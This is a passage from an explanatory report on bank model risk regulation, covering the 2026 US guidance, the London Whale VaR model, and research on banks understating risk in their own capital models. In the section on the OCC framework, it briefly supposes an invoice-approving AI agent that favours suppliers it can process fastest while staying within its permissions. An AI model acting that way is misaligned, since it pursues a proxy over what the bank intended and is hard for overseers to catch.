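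Banks also now have more freedom to use a model before validating it. The 2011 guidance allowed this when validation wasn't feasible, for example because there was too little data. The 2026 guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of an acceptable reason, which businesses can find quite easily. The newer guidance still recommends extra controls and telling the people affected about the model's limitations.

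The Federal Reserve and the other agencies promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance, but they say in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a bank hasn't reviewed its VaR model for three years. An examiner in 2015 could have pointed to the missed annual reviews. An examiner today would have to argue that the neglect had become unsafe, which is harder to do before the bank has lost money.

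### Whether the change was an improvement

The best argument for the new approach is that validators have limited time. A bank might have 1,000 models and enough staff for 200 thorough reviews a year. If it has to review every model annually, each gets about a fifth of the time a thorough review needs, whether it sets the bank's capital or forecasts demand in the staff canteen. The 2026 guidance lets the bank monitor the unimportant models lightly and examine the important ones properly. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2011 text listed a model's importance as a consideration but, unlike the new text, gave banks no framework for assessing it.

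The argument against this approach is that a bank now decides which of its models matter, how often to check them and how independent the checkers should be, while examiners have less power to object. Each of these freedoms is reasonable alone, but together they make the checks depend on the bank wanting to find its own errors. Effective challenge was supposed to work even when parts of the bank did not want those errors found.

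American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, takes a position between the two. It supports removing rules that were slowing careful use of large language models, but objects to removing them without a replacement. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under federal law, regardless of what the regulators called it. The article suggests that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI, so the new guidance may have changed the documentation banks must keep more than the questions they must be able to answer.

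Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited the risks from AI in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The request was about supervision in general rather than the model guidance, but the same objection applies to both.

It is too early to judge the change by its results. A bank that validates its models less this year will save money immediately, but any losses may not appear until the next downturn.

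### Generative AI without a standard

Many banks weren't validating generative and agentic AI even before its exclusion, so the exclusion matters less than it might seem. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a commentary on the trade news site Risk.net, most banks had classified Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants as productivity tools rather than models. This let them introduce the tools without validation while the 2011 guidance was still in force. At least two large banks, however, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default.

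The commentary quotes the head of AI at a large global bank, who says, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind Copilot, that other products build on. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, disagrees. He wants banks to classify generative AI systems and the applications built on them as models, and to validate them formally before use. He accepts that validation can't be as thorough as for a conventional model, and regards human review of the outputs as the most important control against made-up answers. He bases his recommendation on testing whose results he has withheld for confidentiality, so other banks can't check how well it worked.

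A bank can't test everything that a general-purpose model might do, but it can test whether an assistant summarises loan applications accurately. The 2011 guidance took this approach to models bought from other companies. It told banks to ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, test results and limitations, and then to validate their own use of the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, banks could rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with other sources. Such tests would support the claim that the assistant summarises loan applications accurately, but not a claim about what the underlying model optimizes.

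In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, the agencies promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information about banks' use of AI. Such requests invite comments from banks and the public, and often come before new guidance. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) quoted a statement welcoming the plan. By early December, almost eight months after the bulletin, the agencies did not appear to have issued the request.

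*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. A group of attorneys general wants Congress to go further and reverse the agencies' approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

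On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), the closest thing to a replacement so far. The title uses the new name that a recent executive order gave artificial intelligence, and does not refer to machines far more capable than people. The document is a framework for examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems the April guidance left out, and it creates no new requirements for banks.

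Like the 2011 guidance, the framework begins with purpose. The 2011 guidance used the word to mean what the bank wanted a model to estimate, but the OCC (2026) now uses it to mean the actions a system is permitted to carry out. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what the system is and isn't designed to do, which data it may use, who may start it, and when a person has to review or stop it.

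This is a sensible change for systems that act on their own. A bank can check the logs to see whether a payments agent exceeded its permissions, but nobody can yet read the agent's objective directly. The OCC also ranks systems by the harm they could do and the freedom they have, rather than by their sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

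But permissions don't determine what an agent will do within them. An agent allowed to negotiate with suppliers and approve invoices could favour the suppliers whose paperwork it can finish fastest, without breaking a rule. To catch this, the bank would need to compare the agent's choices with what the bank wanted, as it would for any other model. Morrison Foerster report that examiners may find parts of the older approach to validation "instructive", but that the scope, frequency and independence of validation may vary with the use. They also describe monitoring that covers rare, harmful events as well as average performance, which would help with agents that misbehave only occasionally.

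### Britain and Canada

Other countries have kept generative AI inside their rules. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and the regulator expects each bank to name a senior manager accountable for model risk. The statement's definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs, while the US guidance covers only quantitative estimates. A British bank would therefore find it harder to argue that an assistant falls outside the definition because it produces text.

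Canada's Guideline E-23 is more explicit, defining models to include methods based on AI and machine learning. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for both banks and insurers. Like the US agencies, the Canadian regulator expects more scrutiny of riskier models, but it doesn't exclude a model because the technology is new. If a bank has subsidiaries in all three countries, British and Canadian regulators could soon expect it to validate an assistant that falls outside the US model guidance.

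## The London Whale: a reviewed model and an undocumented hedge

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had many of the controls that the 2011 guidance called for, including a group that reviewed models, risk limits, and reports to its chief executive when those limits were broken. In 2012 it still lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made in London. The bank had called these trades a hedge, meaning an investment that offsets losses elsewhere, and had approved a model to measure their risk, but neither the hedge nor the model did what the bank claimed.

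The trades were so large that they disturbed credit markets around the world, and the press nicknamed the unknown trader the London Whale. The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on nearly 90,000 documents. It quotes at length from a report the bank's own task force published two months earlier. Four former employees at the centre of the case refused to speak to the subcommittee, so it relied on their emails, recorded calls and notes from the bank's interviews.

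### A hedge without a description

The trades came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2006 the office began trading credit derivatives, which are bets on whether a company or group of companies will default. One side pays regular premiums and receives a payout after a default, much like someone buying insurance. The other side collects the premiums and pays out if there is a default.

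A bank loses money when its borrowers default, so buying this protection can offset some of its losses. The document that approved the trading in 2006 gave this reason. But the subcommittee found that the bank could not produce documents from the next five years showing which assets the portfolio protected, how staff had chosen its size, or how they measured whether it worked. OCC rules already required banks to define their hedging strategies clearly. The bank's internal auditors examined the trading in 2007 and called it "proprietary position strategies", a term for bets with the bank's own money, without mentioning hedging.

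The portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate payouts, and are much larger than the money invested. The growth in 2012 began with an instruction from senior managers in December 2011 to reduce risk by cutting the office's *risk-weighted assets*. This total counts riskier holdings more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must hold.

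The obvious way to do this was to shrink the portfolio. According to a letter that Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, later sent to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*), the traders estimated that getting rid of enough positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Ina Drew, the head of the office, asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale". They decided instead to keep the protection they had bought and sell protection to others, expecting the two to balance. In March alone they added $40 billion of positions that would lose money if companies defaulted.

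By then the office had sold more protection than it had bought. In a wave of defaults, the bank would have lost money on both its loans and its supposed hedge. Several senior executives told the subcommittee that such a position was inconsistent with protecting the bank against a credit crisis. On 11 April senior managers reviewed an analysis showing that the portfolio would lose money in several scenarios where credit worsened. Two days later the bank's chief financial officer told investors that the portfolio was there to protect the bank from such losses.

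The bank's claim was more credible earlier in the year. In an internal notice on 20 January, the bank estimated that the portfolio would gain $1.6 billion in a simulated credit crisis. The portfolio may therefore have been a hedge in January and a danger by April. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the Senate roughly the same thing when he said that it had "morphed". But because nobody had documented what the hedge was supposed to achieve, there was no way to tell when it had stopped working.

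A hedge can lose money when markets are calm, just as insurance costs money in years without a claim. Credit markets were fairly calm in early 2012, so the loss alone doesn't prove that the portfolio wasn't a hedge. The size of the loss is harder to explain this way, because it was three times all the revenue the portfolio had earned in its first five years.

To test the claim, an outsider would have needed a list of the loans the portfolio protected and estimates of how much the loans would lose, and the portfolio would gain or lose, in a specified downturn. Suppose the loans would lose $2 billion. If the portfolio would gain $1.5 billion, it covers three quarters of the loss. If the traders then sell so much protection that the portfolio would lose $500 million, the bank's total loss rises to $2.5 billion. In calm markets, the bank could reasonably call either version of the portfolio a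 hedge. The outsider would also have needed new estimates whenever the traders substantially changed their positions, as they did within weeks in early 2012.

### A new model in the middle of a breach

The investment office had a limit of $95 million on its 95% VaR, the loss it should exceed on only one day in twenty. The whole bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank's total stayed over its limit for four days.

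Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. According to the request, a new model, due for approval within days, would cut the office's VaR by 44%. Dimon told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers.

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the investment office, had developed the model in about two months and said he had felt rushed. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw trading in the portfolio. The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it from the trading day of 27 January.

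| Investment office's VaR | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $66 million | $132 million |
| 6 April 2012 | $68 million | $192 million |

The new model halved the figure. Its estimate also barely changed between these dates, while the old model's estimate rose by 45% as the traders added positions.

Staff had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million when the new model came in, but the bank left it at $95 million. Drew explained to the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". If a new model halves the measured risk, a $95 million limit permits positions that the old model would have measured at $190 million.

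Investors couldn't see the change either. In April the bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office without mentioning that it had changed the model. The figure was only $3 million higher than in the previous quarter, so the risk appeared about the same. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

#### Whether the old model was too cautious

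The bank said it wanted a more accurate model that would meet new international standards, and it had some evidence that the old one overstated risk. Hagan pointed out that losses should have exceeded a 95% VaR on about five days in every hundred, but had not done so once in the previous year. If the old model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that over 250 trading days would have been:

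$$0.95^{250} \approx 0.0000027$$

That is about one in 370,000. Losses on different days are not fully independent, but the old model was probably too cautious for that year's positions and markets. This was a fair reason to want a new model, but it wasn't evidence that Hagan's model was right, or that the old one would still be too cautious for a portfolio three times as large.

### What the reviewers did

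The bank's Model Review Group, part of its risk division, had to approve every VaR model. Its reviewers found mathematical and operational problems in Hagan's model, and noted that the calculation relied on manual work in spreadsheets, which made it "error prone". They asked the office for plans to correct the problems, including automating the calculation. The office never completed those plans, and the task force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether the calculation had been automated. The OCC later concluded that the bank should have met these essential requirements before using the model.

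The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months. According to the task force, the reviewers did not compare the two models' results, and they did only limited back-testing because the investment office lacked the data for more. A member of the bank's model risk staff emailed the office to propose using the model before the review was finished if the January tests looked all right. A bank representative later told Senate staff that the bank was "not proud" of the testing.

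Notices to senior management gave the expected fall in VaR as 44%, but the subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers had asked why the same trades should look so much safer. Hagan himself was astonished when investigators told him that VaR had fallen by 50% on the first day.

#### The spreadsheets

Hagan both designed and ran the model. He told the subcommittee that the bank never gave him enough money to build a database, so he typed trading data into several spreadsheets every day, often for hours. The task force found poor checks on the data and frequent changes to formulas and code. It also found that the model contained a component the reviewers had never tested or approved.

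One mistake probably halved the volatility that the model used, meaning how much prices and default estimates tend to move. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website that describes the task force's finding, explains that a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. To see the effect, suppose a spreadsheet measures how far an estimated default rate has moved when it rises from 2.0% to 2.2%:

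$$\text{correct: } \frac{2.2-2.0}{(2.2+2.0)/2} \approx 9.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{with the error: } \frac{2.2-2.0}{2.2+2.0} \approx 4.8\%$$

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement comes out at half its true size. In a simple model, halving all the volatilities halves the VaR. A side-by-side comparison would have given the reviewers a reason to look for a faulty formula, though it would not have identified which formula was wrong.

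### Lowering the capital figure

The new VaR model was a small part of a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, which Martin-Artajo proposed to Drew on 22 December 2011. He expected $7 billion of this to come from changing models, including $500 million from the VaR model, and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio. In January the traders showed Drew that the bank's standard method put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion, while the office's own method would give $20.9 billion.

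In March Hagan suggested another way to lower the portfolio's capital requirement. The bank calculated capital for some positions with one model and for the rest with a second. Staff usually chose the model by type of trade, but Hagan proposed dividing the positions between the models so that the total was as low as possible. Two colleagues phoned to warn him against putting such ideas in emails. The bank's analysts then helped him carry out a version of the plan, in which he could divide the existing positions once to minimise the requirement but could not move them between models afterwards.

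Hagan considered the capital rules arbitrary and thought the bank should treat them as a mathematical problem. Regulators allowed banks some freedom to choose between the two models. Senior managers had set a target for risk-weighted assets, which are a proxy for risk. Sorting positions between the models to lower that figure brought the office closer to its target but did not make the trades safer.

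### The warning that staff called garbage

Another of the bank's measures, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimated, at 99% confidence, the most a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. For the investment office it rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. The next result, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

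Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, received it on 2 March and told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". He later told the subcommittee he meant that they were unreliable. Five days later C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran model risk for the whole bank, replied that his team had not changed its model and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. Martin-Artajo disputed both the size of the increase and the method. The traders made their largest purchases in the second half of March, before Drew ordered them to stop on the 23rd.

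The $6.3 billion estimate came close to the bank's eventual loss of at least $6.2 billion partly by luck, though Levin treats it in his letter as an accurate prediction. It was a worst-case estimate for terrible markets, and the bank lost the money in fairly calm ones, on a portfolio that had grown since February. But the estimate correctly showed that the bank could lose billions, while Achilles Macris, the head of the London office, was still estimating in April that further losses would not exceed about $200 million. With estimates so far apart, the bank should have stopped the trading until it knew which one was wrong.

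### Incentives, competence and influence

The bank denied that it had changed the VaR model to give its traders more room. The subcommittee concluded that the push for approval in January came because the traders wanted to end the breach and take more risk. The emails support the subcommittee on the timing. When the office's risk staff explained how they would deal with the breach, they called the new model the most important remedy.

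The task force found that the trader who ordered the new model, the modeller and the office's risk staff all believed the old one overstated risk. Keith Stephan, the office's senior risk officer in London, had co-written the paper explaining Hagan's method, and he told colleagues that "limit issues" should end once the model was approved. The people who were supposed to enforce the limit had helped write the model that removed the problem. They may have been sincere, but their belief also suited them, and they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

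In the review itself, the reviewers' lack of authority was a bigger problem than their competence. They missed the faulty formula but noticed that the spreadsheets were likely to produce errors. Levin's letter quotes the OCC's examination of the bank later in 2012, which found that the Model Review Group could not provide "effective challenge" and lacked stature within the firm. The bank was using 40 VaR models that the group had rejected. It had used another in the investment office for several years without approval because the developers never supplied the documents the reviewers had requested. The group had not told senior management about this. More skilled reviewers might have found more errors in Hagan's model, but the bank could have ignored those too.

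A better review might not have prevented the losses. The office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, and exceeded one limit by more than 1,000%, but nobody forced it to cut its positions. Senior managers had already raised the VaR limit once and could have done so again. However, the head trader, Bruno Iksil, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had stopped him from taking the positions he wanted in January, which is good evidence that the limit constrained him until the new model was introduced.

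#### How far to trust the bank's own account

Much of what is known about the model's faults comes from the bank's task force. Michael Cavanagh, who led it, sat on the bank's Operating Committee, which received the reports of the January breaches. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, questioned the task force's independence, pointing out that its view of Dimon's responsibility matched Dimon's own. Yet JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) called the investment office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor". The task force's findings about the spreadsheets are probably reliable, since they embarrassed the bank, but its conclusions about the bank's top executives deserve more caution.

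### What the regulator missed

The OCC had the power that the bank's reviewers lacked, and no stake in the portfolio's profits. It also received several warnings. In 2011 the bank's reports showed that the investment office had broken its stress limits eight times, but the OCC did not follow up. Later that year it learned that the office had made about $400 million but did not ask how. The office had bet on corporate defaults, and the bet paid off when American Airlines went bankrupt.

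In January 2012 the OCC received notices that the bank had exceeded its VaR limit and that a new model would reduce the office's VaR by 44%. It asked no questions about either. It did not notice when the bank stopped sending some of its monthly reports on the office in February and March. It questioned the bank after the press reported the trades in April, accepted the bank's reassurances, and considered the matter closed by the end of the month.

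The bank made the OCC's job harder. The subcommittee found that the bank never told the regulator about the portfolio's growth in 2011, and that in late January 2012 it said it planned to shrink the portfolio, which it then tripled. An examiner who knew only what the bank volunteered could not have tested the claim that the portfolio was a hedge. But the OCC could have asked, even without knowing the positions, why a new model made them look half as risky.

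In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to correct its failings. The subcommittee recommended that regulators also investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk or required capital. A regulator could spot such models by asking for the old and new models' results for the same day, which in this case were $132 million and $66 million.

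## When banks' own models set their capital: the evidence on bias

JPMorgan Chase's investment office expected more than half of its planned cut in risk-weighted assets to come from changing models. One bank's plan isn't evidence of how common this is, but several groups of researchers have looked for the same behaviour in the records of many banks by comparing different estimates for the same borrower, or forecast losses with actual losses.

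### What a low estimate is worth

A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with too little of it may be unable to repay its depositors. Under the older international rules, a €100 million loan to an ordinary company required €8 million of capital, however likely the company was to default. Since 2007, banks with approved models have been able to use their own estimates of a company's chance of defaulting within a year. They enter the estimate into a formula that requires less capital for safer borrowers. The model's stated purpose is to predict defaults, but the bank saves money when the model underestimates them.

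*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) shows how much capital a bank in Germany could save by underestimating default risk. For the loans they rated safest, banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06% a year, which meant €1.9 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million. About 0.53% of these loans actually defaulted each year, and an estimate of 0.53% would have required €6.1 million.

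A bank with €61 million of capital could therefore make 10 such loans using the accurate estimate, or 32 using the low one. Suppose each default costs the bank half the loan and defaults are independent. Two defaults in a year would wipe out the bank's capital, and the chance of that is about 0.12% with 10 loans and 1.25% with 32. Using the low estimate, the bank earns interest on about three times as many loans and is about ten times as likely to fail, yet it meets its reported requirement in both cases.

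### Honest banks can disagree

A bank's estimate of default risk can be low without being biased. Defaults are rare, so a bank has few of them to learn from. If a bank has 500 loans, each with a 0.5% chance of defaulting in a year, it should expect two or three defaults that year. It has an 8% chance of seeing none and an 11% chance of seeing five or more. Two careful banks with identical borrowers could easily reach very different estimates. Their estimates might also differ because they use data from different years or know different things about a borrower's managers.

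But honest errors should not depend on how much capital the bank would save. Researchers have therefore looked at whether banks' risk estimates fall when they start to determine capital requirements, and whether they are lower at banks that are short of capital.

Germany's switch to the new rules allowed a particularly good comparison. The 45 German banks that adopted their own models had to move their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold. The two estimates were comparable because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them.

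Using the German central bank's loan register for 2008 to 2012, Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The recession can't explain this gap, because the banks were lending to the same company at the same time. Estimates for loans under the new rules, which used them to set capital, were too low in all five years, while those for loans still under the old rules roughly matched the defaults that followed or were slightly too high.

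The gap between estimates and defaults was widest, in proportion, for the loans that banks called safest:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the average estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
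| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Altogether, the banks would have needed an extra €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold.

#### Whether the banks knew

One innocent explanation is a *winner's curse*. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4%, and the true chance is 1.0%. The most optimistic bank is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register records 0.6%. Recorded estimates are therefore too low on average, even when every bank is honest.

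Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt that it explains everything, because banks charged higher interest on loans with lower risk estimates, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that really thought a borrower was unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more. This is good evidence that some people at the banks knew the risk was higher than reported. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small share of the loans.

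Supervisors would also have found the change in estimates hard to see. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new rules, but the bias was larger in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks couldn't change an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs were matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. If loan officers leave out their doubts, the estimates become less accurate while the approved formula stays the same, so a validator who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong.

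Behn and colleagues say that their study is not about outright fraud. Their findings fit many people making small, defensible choices, with nobody having a reason to check whether the choices all lean the same way. Supervisors were also poorly placed to notice, because they examined each model separately, which left few defaults to judge it by, and they didn't see the interest rates.

### Several banks, one loan

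American regulators collect risk estimates from different banks that share the same large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, using records for 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower chances of default. Across a whole loan portfolio, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, which could change risk-weighted assets by about a third for a typical loan.

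Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself at different times. The link therefore can't be explained by some banks being consistently bolder, and so both seeing less risk and holding less capital. They then looked at banks that had arranged loans and so helped to set the interest rates. Estimates from banks short of capital explained those banks' rates less well than other banks' estimates explained theirs. If the banks short of capital had sincerely believed their low estimates, the estimates should have explained their rates equally well. This suggests that these banks priced loans using information missing from the numbers they gave regulators. The published version of the study, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reaches the same conclusions.

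The American and German studies disagree about where the bias is largest. Behn and colleagues found more of it for safe borrowers. They reason that a small cut in a low risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital understated risk more for risky borrowers. They reason that a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save the same amount. If the same formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of a motive. The comparisons between banks lending to the same borrower don't depend on this reasoning and are much more convincing.

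### Trading losses

A bank can check its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate against its trading losses every day, whereas loan defaults take years to accumulate. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compiles the trading results for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. It uses 99% VaR, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) a quarter.

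A bank in trouble may take bigger gambles, but if it reports honestly, its VaR will rise with them. Losses will still exceed VaR on one day in a hundred, so bigger gambles alone shouldn't produce more of these exceptions. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much capital typically varied), it had about 1.2 more exceptions in the next quarter. They roughly estimated that such a bank's reported VaR was about 20% too low.

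Another possible explanation is that the banks with falling capital had poor models, which failed in the 2008 crisis. To separate incentives from modelling skill, Begley and colleagues used the threshold for the yellow zone, where regulators become stricter. A bank enters it with its fifth exception in a year. A bank that already has four or more from the past three quarters will probably enter it anyway, so it has less to lose from understating its risk. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The researchers argue that a bank's modelling skill is unlikely to change abruptly between the third exception and the fourth.

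This is clever, but it doesn't fully rule out bad models as the explanation. A bank with four recent exceptions may be in a turbulent spell with a model that adjusts too slowly. The gap persisted when the researchers compared only banks with two to seven recent exceptions, but that is a wide range, and only 24 of their observations were of banks with four to eight. The loan studies provide better evidence of motive because they compare banks judging the same borrower at the same time.

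#### Models that were too cautious

Other evidence seems to point in the opposite direction. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) examined six large US banks, mostly between January 1998 and March 2000. If the banks' 99% VaR models had been accurate, losses would have exceeded VaR about 36 times in total, but they did so only 16 times. At four of the banks, average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on one day in a hundred. By overstating their risk, these banks raised their own capital requirements.

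Some of the caution came from ordinary features of the models. Banks counted fees as part of their trading profit but left them out of the VaR forecast, so actual results tended to be better than forecast. Some banks also calculated VaR separately for each trading desk and added the figures. If two independent desks each have a VaR of $10 million, the sum is $20 million, but the correct combined figure may be nearer $14 million because the desks will rarely both have a terrible day at once. Regulators required simple addition in such cases. They also penalised banks for too many exceptions but not for too few, which gave banks that distrusted their own models a reason to report high figures.

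The banks' models were not cautious enough during market crises. Of the 16 exceptions, 14 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found much the same pattern at five large US banks a decade later. Before June 2007 the banks' VaRs were roughly twice as high as they should have been, but during the financial crisis losses exceeded them far too often. The models relied on one to five years of past prices, so they adjusted slowly when markets changed.

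These findings show that incentives aren't the only cause of inaccurate risk reports, and that a bank can understate its risk in a crisis without meaning to. They don't conflict with Begley and colleagues, who found that exceptions increased when a bank was short of capital but did not find that banks always report too little risk. The banks in their study averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, slightly fewer than accurate models would produce, so the models would have passed a test based on the overall average. But the average was 0.09 a quarter before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

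### Five years of outside challenge

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began checking banks' models itself. Between 2017 and 2019 its supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, found more than 5,000 failures to meet the rules, and judged about a third of them material (ECB, 2021). The project finished in April 2021 and was the largest the ECB's banking supervisors had ever carried out.

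The ECB let banks keep using their models but ordered them to correct the faults by set deadlines. As a result, the risk-weighted assets covered by the models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to the ECB's press release. With a capital requirement of 8%, that increase means banks need another €22 billion of capital. Risk.net's *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* puts the average fall in banks' main capital ratio at 0.71 percentage points.

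Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) presented the ECB's review as evidence that banks had understated their risks. Correcting random errors should lower about as many estimates as it raises, so a large net increase does suggest that the banks' estimates tended to be too low. But the supervisors were checking whether models followed the rules, not whether loans had defaulted more often than predicted, and part of the increase may reflect deliberately cautious rules. The review is better evidence that outside scrutiny changes models than that banks had biased them on purpose.

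Banks need supervisors' permission to use their own models to set capital, so supervisors had either missed the faults when they approved the models or let them develop afterwards. The second check achieved more because the ECB could compare many banks and, unlike JPMorgan Chase's own reviewers, could make them fix the faults.

Supervisors also need enough time and legal power. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that banks reported less risk after regulators let them use their own models, and that neither flawed modelling nor better measurement could fully explain the drop. It was larger at banks short of capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had to oversee many banks that used their own models.

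### An assumption that changed and a model that didn't

Silicon Valley Bank shows that banks can be tempted to bias a model even when it doesn't set their capital. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A bank can offset this loss if depositors leave their money in accounts that pay little interest, so the longer its model assumes they will stay, the safer the bank looks. For example, if a rate rise would cut the value of a bank's bonds by $10 billion and its deposits would offset $4 billion of that, the net loss would be $6 billion. If the model instead assumes that the same depositors will stay twice as long, and the offset doubles to $8 billion, the net loss falls to $2 billion even though the bank's bonds and customers haven't changed.

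Silicon Valley Bank was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk, and in April 2022 it changed its model to assume that depositors would stay longer. In its April 2023 review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported and noted that it lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. The bank had relied partly on a consultant's study, so its managers may have believed the new assumption. But they adopted it when it solved a problem for them, much as JPMorgan Chase had with its new VaR model. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

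If banks have a reason to choose models that understate their risk, regulators could write the models instead, but the resulting capital requirements may still be too low. The US government tried this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans. Their regulator designed a stress test to determine how much capital they needed to survive a severe downturn, and published the model in detail. The companies had no control over the equations, and they passed the test. In September 2008 the government had to take over both companies, and it eventually gave them almost $190 billion of support.

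The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the test in 2015 and identified two main faults. The regulator had estimated how often borrowers default from older loans and never updated the equations as lending standards changed, and it had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Independence removed the companies' influence over the model, but it didn't give the regulator a reason or an easy procedure to keep the model accurate. The model was written into regulation, so changing it required a rule change. Because the model was published, the companies could also see which kinds of loan it treated as safe. Behn and colleagues have a similar doubt about replacing banks' models with supervisors' models, because banks would adjust their lending to whatever the new model missed.

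### Floors under the estimates

International regulators chose to keep banks' models but limit how much capital the models can save. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor*. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (RWA) with its own models and again with the regulators' standard method, then uses:

$$\text{RWA} = \max\big(\text{own models' total},\; 0.725 \times \text{standard total}\big)$$

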